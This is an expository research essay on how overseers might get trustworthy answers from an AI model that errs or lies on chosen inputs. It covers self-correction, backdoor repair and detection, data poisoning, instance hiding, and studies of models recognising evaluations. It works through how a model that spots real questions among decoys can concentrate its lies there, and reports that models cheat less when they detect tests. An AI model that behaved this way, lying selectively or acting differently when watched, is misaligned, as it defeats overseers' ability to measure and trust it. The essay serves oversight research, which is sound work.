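When the labels are close to a polynomial of degree d, the defender samples d + 1 points on the line and interpolates. The model may be badly wrong on up to 1/(20d) of inputs, but elsewhere it must be within δ/(4(80nd²)ᵈ) of the labels, where δ is the final error. For a quadratic function of 100 variables and a final error of 0.1, this tolerance is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

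Even a better algorithm could not avoid this kind of loss altogether. In 100 dimensions, for example, the function 1 − |x|², where |x| is the distance from the centre of the ball, is below 0.1 on 99.5% of the ball but equals 1 at the centre. A model that always outputs 0 is therefore nearly right on most of the ball for this function, and exactly right everywhere for the function that is always 0. A defender who can only call the model cannot tell whether the answer at the centre should be 0 or 1.

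### Why not query nearby points?

Randomised smoothing is a common defence against inputs that someone has slightly altered to fool a model. The defender adds random noise to the input many times and averages the model's answers, so inputs that are close together get nearly the same averaged answer. The 2022 paper shows that this also neutralises backdoors that need only a small change to the input, as long as the true labels vary smoothly. But the noise has to be larger than the attacker's change, and more noise makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses a bigger change.

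An attacker targeting a particular x* can also make the model wrong throughout the neighbourhood that smoothing samples. As with the inner ball, this need not noticeably affect average accuracy. Correlated sampling avoids the problem because each of its queries could be anywhere in the region. But smoothing assumes much less about the labels, since many functions are smooth without being close to a low-degree polynomial.

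### Detecting the trigger when it arrives

A defender could also wait for a suspicious input and try to recognise it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) describe this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker picks an input distribution and an original function f from some class. A trigger x* is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker then picks another function f* from the same class that differs from f at x* but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and must say which it is. The defender can read the function's full description.

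The trigger in this game has to be random. If attackers knew it in advance, they could start with a function that already had an exception at that input and then remove the exception, so the defender could not tell which version was the original.

With unlimited computing time, the defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/v. Here v is the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender takes small random samples of the suspect function's outputs, learns a new function from each sample, and takes a majority vote of the new functions on the suspicious input. A sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs usually contains none of the altered ones, so most of the new functions lack the backdoor.

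When computing time is limited, whether a defence is possible depends on the class. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class, an efficient defender can protect it. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only needs to run the tree once and check whether the input took an unusually long path. But for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, standard cryptographic assumptions rule out any efficient defence, because the attacker can scramble the code so that the original and altered versions look alike. Christiano and colleagues did not find a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, and AISI lists this among its open problems.

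In the game, the attacker chooses the distribution and the function, but the trigger is random. The repair method instead takes the distribution and the labels as given and lets the attacker choose the input, so it better suits an overseer who needs a guarantee for each question. A defender who wins the game 99% of the time may still lose whenever the trigger is one of a small set of important questions.

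How the backdoor got into the model also matters. The attacker in the game writes the altered function directly, but many practical attacks use data poisoning, in which the attacker adds mislabelled examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor that enters only through the labels cannot be much harder to reconstruct than it was to install. If training on labelled examples taught the model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get the same rule.

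Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one experiment, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86–94% accuracy, and models trained by the defender with 85–93%. In the other experiment, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The backdoored models memorised most of their training examples, but on new lists both they and the defender's models did no better than chance.

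This result helps less if the defender has never seen a trigger. Kaneko separates obtaining examples from learning the rule, and the theorem makes only the second easy. When examples are unavailable, Kaneko describes removal without detection as the natural response. The theorem also does not cover an attacker who edits the weights or tampers with the training randomness, as in the 2022 constructions.

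### Asking for a proof of each answer

An overseer who can't repair the model can require a proof of each answer, as with the self-proving models of Amit and colleagues in the algebra example. Their checker is sound, meaning it almost never accepts a wrong answer, but the model may fail to prove some right ones. A backdoor could therefore stop the model from proving its answer to a chosen question, but would have at most a small chance of getting a wrong answer accepted.

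This kind of guarantee depends on the checker, not on the model's average accuracy or on a random self-reduction for f. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) points out that self-proving models rely on hand-crafted checkers instead of learned ones. A learned checker might cover more questions, but its soundness would depend on how well it had learned. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people also make mistakes when they check a model's answers, while most work on verification either assumes that they don't or uses verification only for training.

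Chen and colleagues extend proofs by a single model to tasks that include human judgments. Suppose a model claims that one drug is safer than another, based on 10,000 patient records that each need a doctor's judgment. Suppose also that changing up to 5% of the judgments would not change the conclusion. The model lists all its judgments. If its conclusion is false, more than 5% of the listed judgments must be wrong, so a doctor who checks 90 at random has about a 99% chance of finding a wrong one. The same number of checks would be enough for a million records.

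The model must also prove that its conclusion follows from the list, with a proof that the checker can verify by reading only a few entries. If some questions depend on earlier answers, the model must first send checksums of its lists, which limit how much it can change the lists to suit the checks. The most efficient of these protocols are sound only against a model that cannot break the cryptography they use.

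The method fails if the conclusion depends on every judgment. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no protocol of this kind can handle all such tasks, because the checker would have to verify every reply. They give a long legal contract as an example of a document that takes too much work to check in full, but one bad clause can ruin a contract. Their other protocol does not need the conclusion to withstand errors and requires only one reply from the outside source, but the source's replies must follow a low-degree polynomial. A database can meet this condition because a standard construction extends it to such a polynomial.

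### Which labels qualify

Besides labels close to linear functions and low-degree polynomials, Goldwasser and colleagues can handle labels close to what they call Fourier-heavy functions. Here the inputs are strings of n values, each 1 or −1, and all strings are equally likely. Any function of such strings is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of a chosen subset of the values. A function is τ-heavy if every nonzero weight is at least τ in absolute value.

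The repair for this family is global. The defender first queries the model using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which lists the parities with large weights. Every model that meets the accuracy requirement almost certainly leads to the same list. The defender then discards the model and estimates the weights from fresh labelled examples. The attacker can influence the result only through the list, so the clean model has almost exactly the same distribution whichever model they supplied. This guarantee is stronger than in the linear case, where the attacker keeps some control within the error margin.

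The accuracy requirement is again strict. For yes-or-no labels, the model's error rate can be at most (τ/12)², and some τ-heavy yes-or-no function must match the labels equally well. Decision trees of depth 7 on 128 input variables are τ-heavy with τ = 1/64, which allows about one error in 590,000 inputs. But the repair can save much computation. For trees whose depth is the base-2 logarithm of n, the repair takes polynomial time, while the known method of learning them from random examples takes time roughly n to the power log n.

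A family can't qualify if its labels have no structure, because the answers at some inputs then give no information about the answers at others. Goldwasser and colleagues show that repair by querying the model then needs about as much data as learning from scratch. They also use a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman to show that no such method can beat learning in general if it has to work for every input distribution. This is one reason all their repairs assume uniformly distributed inputs.

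Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether broader families that are common in real data also qualify, and whether access to a model's weights would help. AISI's research agenda still lists the question of when defence against backdoors is possible as an open problem.

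## Can the AI work out which question matters?

A self-corrector never asks the model the important question directly. It sends random queries instead, and the model can't save its lies for the important question if it can't tell which question that is. Complexity theorists call this instance hiding, which means getting a stronger party's help with an input without revealing the input.

*On Hiding Information from an Oracle*, by Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian, describes two players, A and B. A wants to know f(x) but lacks the power to compute it. B, which theorists call an oracle, can compute f for any input. A disguises x as another input y, gets f(y) from B and uses it to work out f(x), without letting B infer x from y. In the discrete logarithm example, the program is B and y is b·gʳ.

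### Why two queries can reveal the input

Most of the random self-reductions described so far need more than one query, and their secrecy depends on who receives the queries. The corrector for linear functions queries f at x + r and at r. Suppose all arithmetic is modulo 11, x is 3 and r is 9, so x + r is 1. The overseer sends 1 to one party and 9 to another.

The party that receives 1 can't rule out any input. If x were 0, r would have been 1, and if x were 5, r would have been 7. Each of the 11 possible inputs goes with exactly one value of r, and all values of r are equally likely. The party that receives 9 learns nothing about x either, because the overseer drew that number without looking at x. But if the two parties share their numbers, they can subtract 9 from 1 and get −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Even if they don't know which of them received r, they can narrow x down to 3 or 8.

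Erata and colleagues describe the same arrangement for the sigmoid function, in which a weak device sends r to one powerful device and x + r to another. This hides x only approximately if x can be any real number, because a large x makes a large x + r more likely.

### The limit for a single oracle

Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian showed that no efficient method can compute an NP-hard function f with one oracle's help while revealing only the length of x, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. A function is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Beaver, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1997) note in *Locally Random Reductions* that the result holds even if the oracle has unlimited power, always answers correctly and converses with the asker for many rounds.

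The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of problem classes, each allowing one more switch between "there is" and "for every" in the statement of a problem than the one before. Most complexity theorists believe that it has infinitely many distinct levels. If it collapsed, all classes above some level would be the same.

The limit is easiest to explain when there is only one query and recovery never fails. Secrecy requires the query to have the same distribution for every x of a given length. For any query y* that the method sometimes sends, we can record the oracle's answer. Since y* is equally likely whatever x is, every x of that length has some r that leads to y*. This r is a short proof of the value of f(x), because anyone can check that x and r lead to y* and then calculate f(x) from the recorded answer.

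For an NP-hard problem such as deciding whether a logical formula can be true, every "yes" has a short proof, which is an assignment that makes the formula true. Nobody knows how to give a short proof for every "no". The hiding method would provide such proofs, using a single recorded answer for each input length. Fortnow and Szegedy, in *On the Power of Two-Local Random Reductions*, cite a theorem by Yap that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its third level.

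The limit applies only to perfect secrecy, and some encryption schemes let a computer process data it can't read. These schemes would hide a question from the company that runs the model, but they don't help an overseer who distrusts the model. The encrypted computation produces the same answer as the ordinary one, so a model that gives a false answer about x would give the same false answer when x is encrypted.

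### Hiding any function from several oracles

Several separate oracles can do what one can't. Beaver and Feigenbaum proved that m + 1 oracles are enough to compute any yes-or-no function of m bits without any single oracle learning more about the input x than its length. They used the polynomial construction that later became the standard self-corrector, sending each of the m + 1 points on the random line to a separate oracle.

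Beaver and colleagues reduced the number of oracles to about m/log m by grouping the bits, which made the queries longer. Two oracles may be too few. Fortnow and Szegedy prove that an asker who sends one question to each of two oracles, and gets one bit back from each, can't hide an NP-hard function unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level.

As in self-correction, this works only if the oracles can evaluate the polynomial, not just the original function. For example, the original function might be the rule that a drug should be withdrawn if at least two of three trials showed harm. With 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, the rule agrees with the polynomial ab + ac + bc − 2abc. An oracle might be given the point (5, 2, 9) and have to return the polynomial's value there, which is 3 modulo 11. No trial has a result of 5, so the query has no meaning as a question about drugs.

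Someone who knows this rule can still do the sum. A question in ordinary language has no short formula, and the polynomial's value at a random point is a weighted sum of the answers to every possible question of the same length. A 100-character question takes 700 bits at seven bits per character. There are about 5 × 10²¹⁰ strings of that length, and the sum has a term for each string whose answer is yes. Beaver and colleagues acknowledge that the polynomial can be too long to write down. This doesn't matter in their theory, because the oracles have unlimited power, but nobody knows how to put such a query to a language model.

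Hiding an input also doesn't make the answers correct. The theorems assume that the oracles always answer correctly, whereas a self-corrector needs only an average-case guarantee. *Instance-Hiding Proof Systems* (Beaver, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1993) shows how several untrusted oracles can prove the value of f(x) without learning x. This is possible for exactly those functions that a nondeterministic machine can compute in exponential time. That class is very large, but each function in it still needs an exact definition.

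### Separate sessions as separate oracles

An overseer who has only one model could run each query in a separate session. In Fortnow and Szegedy's description, separate oracles cannot talk to each other or listen to each other's conversations with the asker. Sessions of one model don't meet this condition if a memory feature carries notes between them, or if they can read a shared log or write to the same files. This separation also matters when an overseer cross-examines copies of a model to find contradictions.

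Copies of a model also have identical weights, so they share any convention learned in training. They therefore count as oracles that may have colluded before the protocol but are kept apart during it. *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990) uses as many oracles as x has bits to hide any yes-or-no function in this case, but shows that two are enough if the oracles have never colluded.

Prior agreement does not break the secrecy of that method, because no convention can recover x from a number that is independent of x. Such agreement becomes a problem when the queries carry information. If they are ordinary questions, every copy will treat the same features of the wording as signs that a question is important.

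If up to t sessions might share information, the overseer can replace the random line with a random curve of degree t, on which any t points together reveal nothing about x. This takes dt + 1 queries for a polynomial of degree d. With t = 10, a linear function needs 11 queries, so a 1% error rate can spoil up to 11% of trials. The permanent of a 20 × 20 matrix needs 201 queries, and plain interpolation has no guarantee of working at that error rate.

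### What an ordinary question gives away

An overseer who can't randomise a question might hide it among decoys, which are other questions whose answers the overseer already knows. Even if the overseer asks each question in a separate session, the AI can still see what the question contains. If the AI is asked to review a patch for a hospital's drug-dosing software before it goes live tonight, it can tell that the stakes would be high, and 3,000 lines of consistent but slightly untidy code suggest that the request is real.

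Researchers have mostly studied whether models can tell tests from real use, which is a closely related ability. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) sorts the clues that appear in models' written reasoning into three categories. A model may notice artificial details such as mock websites, remember a well-known benchmark, or infer from the situation that someone is assessing it. According to the paper, larger models rely less on format and more on context. This makes oversight harder, since format is much easier to change than context.

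Using real questions as decoys would remove some of these clues, but the difference in stakes would remain. If the decoys are homework questions from actual users and the question that matters is about the hospital, a model can pick it out without considering whether it is being tested. The decoys would need to be about as serious as that question, and the overseer would have to know their answers.

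### How well models recognise tests

Needham and colleagues (2025) built the first dedicated benchmark for this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 benchmark contained 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, and nine leading models had to say whether each came from a test or from real use. The best AUROC was 0.83, and 0.95 for agent transcripts. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

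EvalDetectBench updates the method with 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. It also chooses up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, because questions that work well on one model can work badly on another. One of the 20 asks whether a subtly wrong answer would be likely to harm anyone. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three closed-source families the newest model scored highest.

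Some of this success may reflect how the sample was put together. Coding sessions make up a larger share of the real transcripts than of the tests, which include many short questions and answers. The results also depend on which model wrote the real conversations, which explained about 11% of the variation in scores in a separate experiment.

A model could also hide its ability by answering dishonestly, and Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether models do. Researchers can avoid this problem by looking at internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of six models and separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in each. This shows that the information is present in the model but not that the model uses it. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language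 Models* (2025) found that the ability grows with model size along a power law.

The most lopsided results come from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work. It labelled 98.9–100% of transcripts as tests in each of six groups of standard evaluations, but only 5.38% of 300,000 real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

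*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., 2026) tested a harder case, in which developers try to make the test look real. It studied automated audits, where one model invents a scenario and simulates its tools to see whether a target model misbehaves. A copy of the target then had to rank one audit transcript and one real conversation by realism. In the improved audits, another copy of the target criticised each of the auditor's moves before the audit continued.

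| Target model | Ranks the real conversation first, standard audits | Ranks the real conversation first, improved audits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86% | 77% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, was easier to fool. In a similar experiment with a different auditor, it ranked the standard audit as more realistic 66% of the time.

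But the more realistic audits also strayed further from what they were meant to test. High-stakes scenarios, such as an opportunity for a model to copy itself to another computer, are rare in real use, which makes them suspicious in themselves. There were other clues too. When Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits from the first messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared them with the originals, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still ranked the real session first more than 80% of the time.

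### How recognition weakens the guarantee

Suppose an overseer mixes one real question with k − 1 decoys. The model lies on a fraction ε of all questions, but never more than once per batch, so it lies in a fraction kε of batches. If s is the chance that such a lie falls on the real question, then:

Pr [ lie on the real question ] = k · s · ε

A model that can't tell the questions apart has s = 1/k, so it lies on real questions at the same rate ε as on all the others. A model with a larger s lies on real questions at a rate of ksε. For example, a model that always finds the real question among 100 (s = 1, k = 100) can lie on 10% of real questions while lying on only 0.1% of questions overall.

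An AUROC of 0.89 means a model picks the real item from a random pair 89% of the time. For larger batches, the result depends on how the model's scores are distributed. The table assumes the scores for real questions and decoys follow bell curves of equal width, and that the model lies on 0.1% of questions.

| Batch size and ability | Chance of picking the real question | Lies on real questions | Lies on decoys for each lie on a real question |
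|---|---|---|---|
| 10, guessing | 10% | 0.1% | 9 |
| 10, AUROC 0.89 | 59% | 0.6% | 0.7 |
| 100, guessing | 1% | 0.1% | 99 |
| 100, AUROC 0.89 | 24% | 2.4% | 3.2 |

The last column matters because the overseer can recognise a lie only on a decoy. With 100 questions and a model that guesses which one is real, the overseer catches 99 lies on average for each one that succeeds. If the model has an AUROC of 0.89, the overseer catches about three. Larger batches still help to expose a lying model, but for a given overall rate of lying, they don't lower the rate on real questions.

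Separate sessions prevent a model from comparing the questions, but it can still judge each one on its own. For example, a model that lied exactly when GPT-5.2 labelled a conversation as real would lie in about 95% of real conversations but in at most 1.1% of the transcripts in any of the six groups of tests. In the group that tests for scheming, it would lie in about one in 10,000 transcripts.

Williams and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using real conversations as tests. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of these replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones, so the imaginary liar would lie in about 95% of them too.

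This is harder when an agent uses tools, because someone has to simulate what the tools would have returned. In pairs of one real and one simulated continuation, a classifier based on GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, when the simulator had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool calls and read-only access to network services.

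Replay makes the measured error rate more relevant to real use, but the guarantee still covers only the average. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of a million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%.

### Does recognition change what models do?

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it does in real use. Anthropic has looked in its models' internal activations for signs that recognising a test is connected to behaviour, and cheema (2026) discusses the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model found that awareness of being tested was linked to a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this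 made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, an overseer can't use the 43% to correct a measured error rate.

Models that recognize a test do not always behave better in it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the success rate in opposite directions.

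In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found a large effect in a small experiment with a newer model. The experiment used a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. The result need not contradict Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because the added line announced a test and also told the model that the test was about its behaviour.

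## Why is it hard to randomise a question in ordinary language?

Decoys and replayed conversations leave the important question unchanged. A random self-reduction would replace it with random questions, but nobody has found such a reduction for ordinary language.

A company gives a new drug to 200 patients and a placebo to 200 others. Within a year, 30 patients on the drug and 44 on the placebo have a heart attack, and the company concludes in its report that the drug prevents heart attacks. An overseer asks a model whether this conclusion follows from the data, and attaches the report and all 400 patient records.

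### The definition applied to a drug trial

A query function has to combine the question with something random. Computers store text as numbers, so the overseer could add a random number to the question, wrapping around at the number of possible texts of that length. The result is a uniformly random text, as the definition requires, but it is almost certainly gibberish. Even if 10⁴⁰ strings of 100 characters were sensible questions, the probability that a random string of that length is one of them would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷¹. Gibberish has no right answer, and any answer we assigned it would be unconnected to the trial.

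Feigenbaum and Fortnow's looser definition doesn't require uniform queries, so an overseer could draw sensible questions at random from a log of past traffic. These questions would reveal nothing about the trial, but their answers wouldn't help the overseer judge it either.

The corrector for linear functions splits x into two random numbers whose answers together determine f(x). It is easy to split the text of a question this way but hard to split its answer. Splitting the answer would take two or more ordinary questions that each reveal nothing about the trial but whose answers together determine whether its conclusion follows.

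The recovery function also can't just repeat the model's answer to a single query, as an overseer might do with a paraphrase. If it did, and that query could be any question in the domain, every question would need the same answer as x. So the right answer has to change from query to query, and the overseer has to know how it changes without knowing what it is. In the logarithm example, the answer goes up by r. In ordinary language, the overseer can ask whether the conclusion fails to follow, which turns a yes into a no, but this is still a question about the same trial.

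Finally, the equation needs an exact value for f(x), and the trial may not provide one. If the drug did nothing, a difference this large in either direction would occur about 7% of the time, and one this large in the drug's favour about 3.6% of the time. The usual threshold is 5%, so whether the result is significant depends on whether a one-sided or two-sided test is appropriate. An honest expert might say that depends on what the company planned in advance.

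Erata and colleagues define an approximate random self-reduction that allows two kinds of failure. Recovery may fail for a fraction ρ of the random draws, and for a fraction ξ of inputs it may fail more often than that. A majority vote over repeated draws can correct the first kind if ρ is below one half. Allowing the second kind removes the guarantee for any particular question, because that question may be among the exceptions.

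### Rewording stays close to the original

An overseer could instead reword the question many times and take a vote. But the rewordings are local, since they are all about the same trial, whereas a self-corrector's queries are global, meaning that each could be anywhere in the domain.

An example from Goldwasser and colleagues shows that local changes to an input can disable some backdoors but not others. A tax authority buys a model that flags suspicious filings, and the supplier has built in a backdoor. In one version, the model approves any filing with a secret small change, such as "133 E 64th St." in place of "133 East 64th Street". An overseer who rewrote every address in a standard format would probably destroy this trigger. In the other version, the model approves all filings from people on a secret list. However the overseer words such a filing, it still concerns the same person,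 so every vote is for approval. Randomised smoothing has the same weakness with numerical inputs.

An average-case guarantee provides almost no assurance about such a neighbourhood. As shown earlier, if the model's error rate on the test traffic is ε and no query is more than c times as likely as in that traffic, the probability of an error on each query is at most cε. Suppose that one in a billion questions in that traffic is some version of the question about this trial. A procedure that always asks some version of it makes at least one version at least a billion times as likely, so c is at least a billion. If the model errs on one question in a million, the bound is at least 1,000, which is useless because a probability never exceeds 1.

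Voting over rewordings can still remove mistakes that depend on the wording. How much it helps depends on how correlated the errors are across rewordings, which researchers have to measure because no theorem limits that correlation.

### Exact problems can resist randomising too

Precise language alone would not solve the problem. In 3-SAT, the input is a logical formula made of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. This question is precise, but 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as anything in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. Feigenbaum and Fortnow's theorem implies that 3-SAT probably has no non-adaptive random self-reduction, in which the overseer chooses all the queries in advance.

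Their proof shows that such a reduction would let a checker verify "no" answers as well. Suppose 3-SAT had a reduction with three queries and almost no recovery failures. To confirm that a formula x has no solution, the checker generates the queries for 243 independent runs of the reduction and sends all 729 to a powerful but untrusted prover. The prover must support each "yes" with a satisfying assignment, so it can lie only by answering "no" when the correct answer is "yes". The checker knows how many "yes" answers to expect for each of the three query functions, because the distribution of the queries doesn't depend on x. It accepts if all 243 runs lead to "no" for x and no query function's count of "yes" answers is 54 or more below its expected value.

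If x does have a solution, the prover has to lie in every run. It therefore tells at least 243 lies, at least 81 of them about the same query function. The prover can avoid detection only if, by chance, there are more than 27 extra formulas with solutions for that function. This has a probability of at most 0.25% for each function, so the checker catches the prover more than 99% of the time. Earlier results show that such an exchange can be turned into a short proof, given a little advice for each formula length, and the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its third level.

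This count relies on the queries having the same distribution for every x. Even an exponentially small dependence on x invalidates the argument, as Bogdanov and Trevisan (2006) point out in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*. They reach the same conclusion for non-adaptive procedures whose queries depend on x in any way, provided the procedure runs in polynomial time and works with every solver whose error rate is below some limit. That limit may shrink as the inputs get longer, but no faster than one over a polynomial.

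The proof uses the fact that the procedure must work with any solver that has a low error rate. The procedure can ask about only a small fraction of inputs unusually often. A solver that answered "no" to all of those inputs would still have a low error rate, so the procedure must work with it. A checker can therefore skip these queries and treat their answers as "no". The remaining queries are spread widely enough for the checker to hide them among random inputs and count "yes" answers as before.

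The theorem also covers procedures that use a solver for a different NP problem, with inputs drawn from any distribution a computer can sample efficiently. It therefore rules out most of the obvious ways to turn a model that is right about most formulas into one that is right about any given formula. An overseer can still demand an assignment with every "yes" and check it, so only false "no" answers can go unnoticed.

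Feigenbaum and Fortnow show that some problems at least as hard as 3-SAT have random self-reductions, such as deciding whether most assignments satisfy a formula, so 3-SAT's hardness alone doesn't explain the barrier. Counting solutions has an algebraic structure that deciding whether one exists seems to lack. An overseer could turn a 3-SAT question into a counting question and randomise that, but the model would then have to be right about most random instances of the harder problem.

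Some problems in NP also have worst-case to average-case reductions. Bogdanov and Trevisan cite Miklós Ajtai's result on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A program that usually finds the shortest vector in random lattices of a certain kind can be used to build one that finds an approximate answer for every lattice. But this approximate problem has short proofs for both "yes" and "no" answers, so it is unlikely to be NP-complete.

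### Using the solver's code

Both theorems treat the solver as a black box that the procedure can query but not inspect. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* notes two remaining possibilities: a procedure could choose later queries based on earlier answers, or use the solver's code.

In *Non-black-box Worst-case to Average-case Reductions within NP*, Hirahara (2018) overcame the barrier with a reduction for a problem about the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. The proof requires the solver to be an efficient program, so the reduction does not work for an arbitrary black box. According to *On Nonadaptive Security Reductions of Hitting Set Generators*, this was the first non-black-box reduction of its kind within NP.

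A later theorem, in *Average-Case Hardness of NP from Exponential Worst-Case Hardness Assumptions* (Hirahara, 2021), covers many more problems. If every problem in NP were easy on average, then every problem in a class called UP would have an algorithm that solves it on every input. UP contains the problems in NP for which each "yes" has exactly one proof. Hirahara's report for the Japanese funding agency JST gives the running time as 2^O(n/log n). For an input of 1,000 bits, ignoring constants, this would cut an exhaustive search from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps to about 2¹⁰⁰, still far too many to carry out.

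The theorem also assumes much more than an overseer of an AI model could. The average-case algorithms must cover all of NP and must never give a wrong answer, though they may be slow or give up on some inputs. An AI model can be wrong without warning. *Errorless Versus Error-Prone Average-Case Complexity* notes that reductions that tolerate errors exist for much larger classes of problems, but nobody has found them for NP as a whole. The assumption of access to code is more encouraging, since developers have their models' weights. But Hirahara's proofs use the solver's efficiency to answer questions about computation, and nobody has shown how to do something similar for questions about drug trials.

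### What the events of October 2026 changed

Complexity theorists often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that 3-SAT takes exponential time, or its stronger version, SETH. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted both with a faster algorithm. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) explains that the many statements researchers had derived from the two hypotheses have lost that support but may still be true. In the same month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) refuted two other common assumptions, about finding three numbers that add up to zero and about finding shortest paths in a network.

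Some arguments that a problem is hard on average relied on such assumptions. They assumed that a problem was hard in the worst case, then used a reduction to show that random instances were hard too. The assumption is now known to be false, but the reduction still turns a solver for random instances into a solver for all instances. An overseer needs only the reduction, while cryptographers also need the assumption because they want problems to be hard. The barriers for NP-complete problems are also unaffected, since they assume only that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse.

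### Searching for reductions automatically

If experts can't see a random self-reduction for some kind of question, software might still find one. The most successful attempt so far is Bitween, the software with which Erata and colleagues found reductions for 64 of 80 functions. After fitting an equation to a function's values, it discards terms with very small weights and rounds the other weights to simple fractions. A computer algebra system then checks whether the equation holds in general. For the sigmoid function σ, 15 random samples were enough to find

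σ(x) = σ(x + r)·(σ(r) − 1) / [ 2σ(x + r)·σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r) ]

A language model that proposes query functions can use Bitween's fitting and checking tools. Claude Opus 4.1 found reductions this way for functions that had none with the standard queries, including e^(x²). It also found them for all 17 functions in a further test on objects such as matrices and quaternions (four-dimensional numbers).

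All of these targets are mathematical, and the method depends on that. It needs inputs that a computer can draw at random, outputs that fit into equations, and a way to check a proposed equation. Of the 1,654 equations that Claude Opus 4.1 produced with Bitween's tools, 26 failed the check, compared with 172 of the 711 it produced without them. A language model could also propose rules that relate the answers to different questions in ordinary language, but no algebra system could pick out the bad rules.

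Failure to find a reduction doesn't prove that none exists. Erata and colleagues searched only for equations of degree two or three. They point out that a function without a known reduction may need a higher degree or a different representation. Bitween is therefore evidence that automation can replace much of the expert's work once a problem is in mathematical form.

### When part of the question has structure

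Some ordinary questions contain an algebraic problem. Suppose a government asks whether its power grid is reliable enough. If lines fail independently, the chance that the grid stays connected is a polynomial in each line's chance of working, with a degree no higher than the number of lines. Nobody knows an efficient way to calculate this chance exactly for every large network. An overseer could work modulo a large prime and use the polynomial self-corrector to get the value from a model that is usually right.

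But the model would have to be right when the chances of working are random remainders such as 48,213, which no engineer would enter. The self-corrector also can't be used to check whether lines fail independently or to decide what level of reliability is enough. In the drug trial, the core calculation is simple enough for the overseer to do without a model, and all the difficulty is in the judgments around it.

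Translating a question into code or formal logic can capture more of it. An overseer who has a formal statement can ask for a proof and have a program such as Lean check every step. As with self-proving models, the proof lets the overseer verify that particular answer without a random self-reduction. This option has grown quickly. In 2022, Fortnow thought it would be a long time before an AI system could fill in the details of the informal proofs in his papers and verify them, but less than five years later, AI models were finding proofs themselves (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026, *Another Step Towards Optiland*).

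The proof checker can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that people still need to check the statement of a machine-checked proof. Even in mathematics, the formal statement can differ from the original. Fortnow and Gasarch mention that OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than its paper on 3-SAT. The gap doesn't affect the refutation, and experts can spot it because both bounds are precise.

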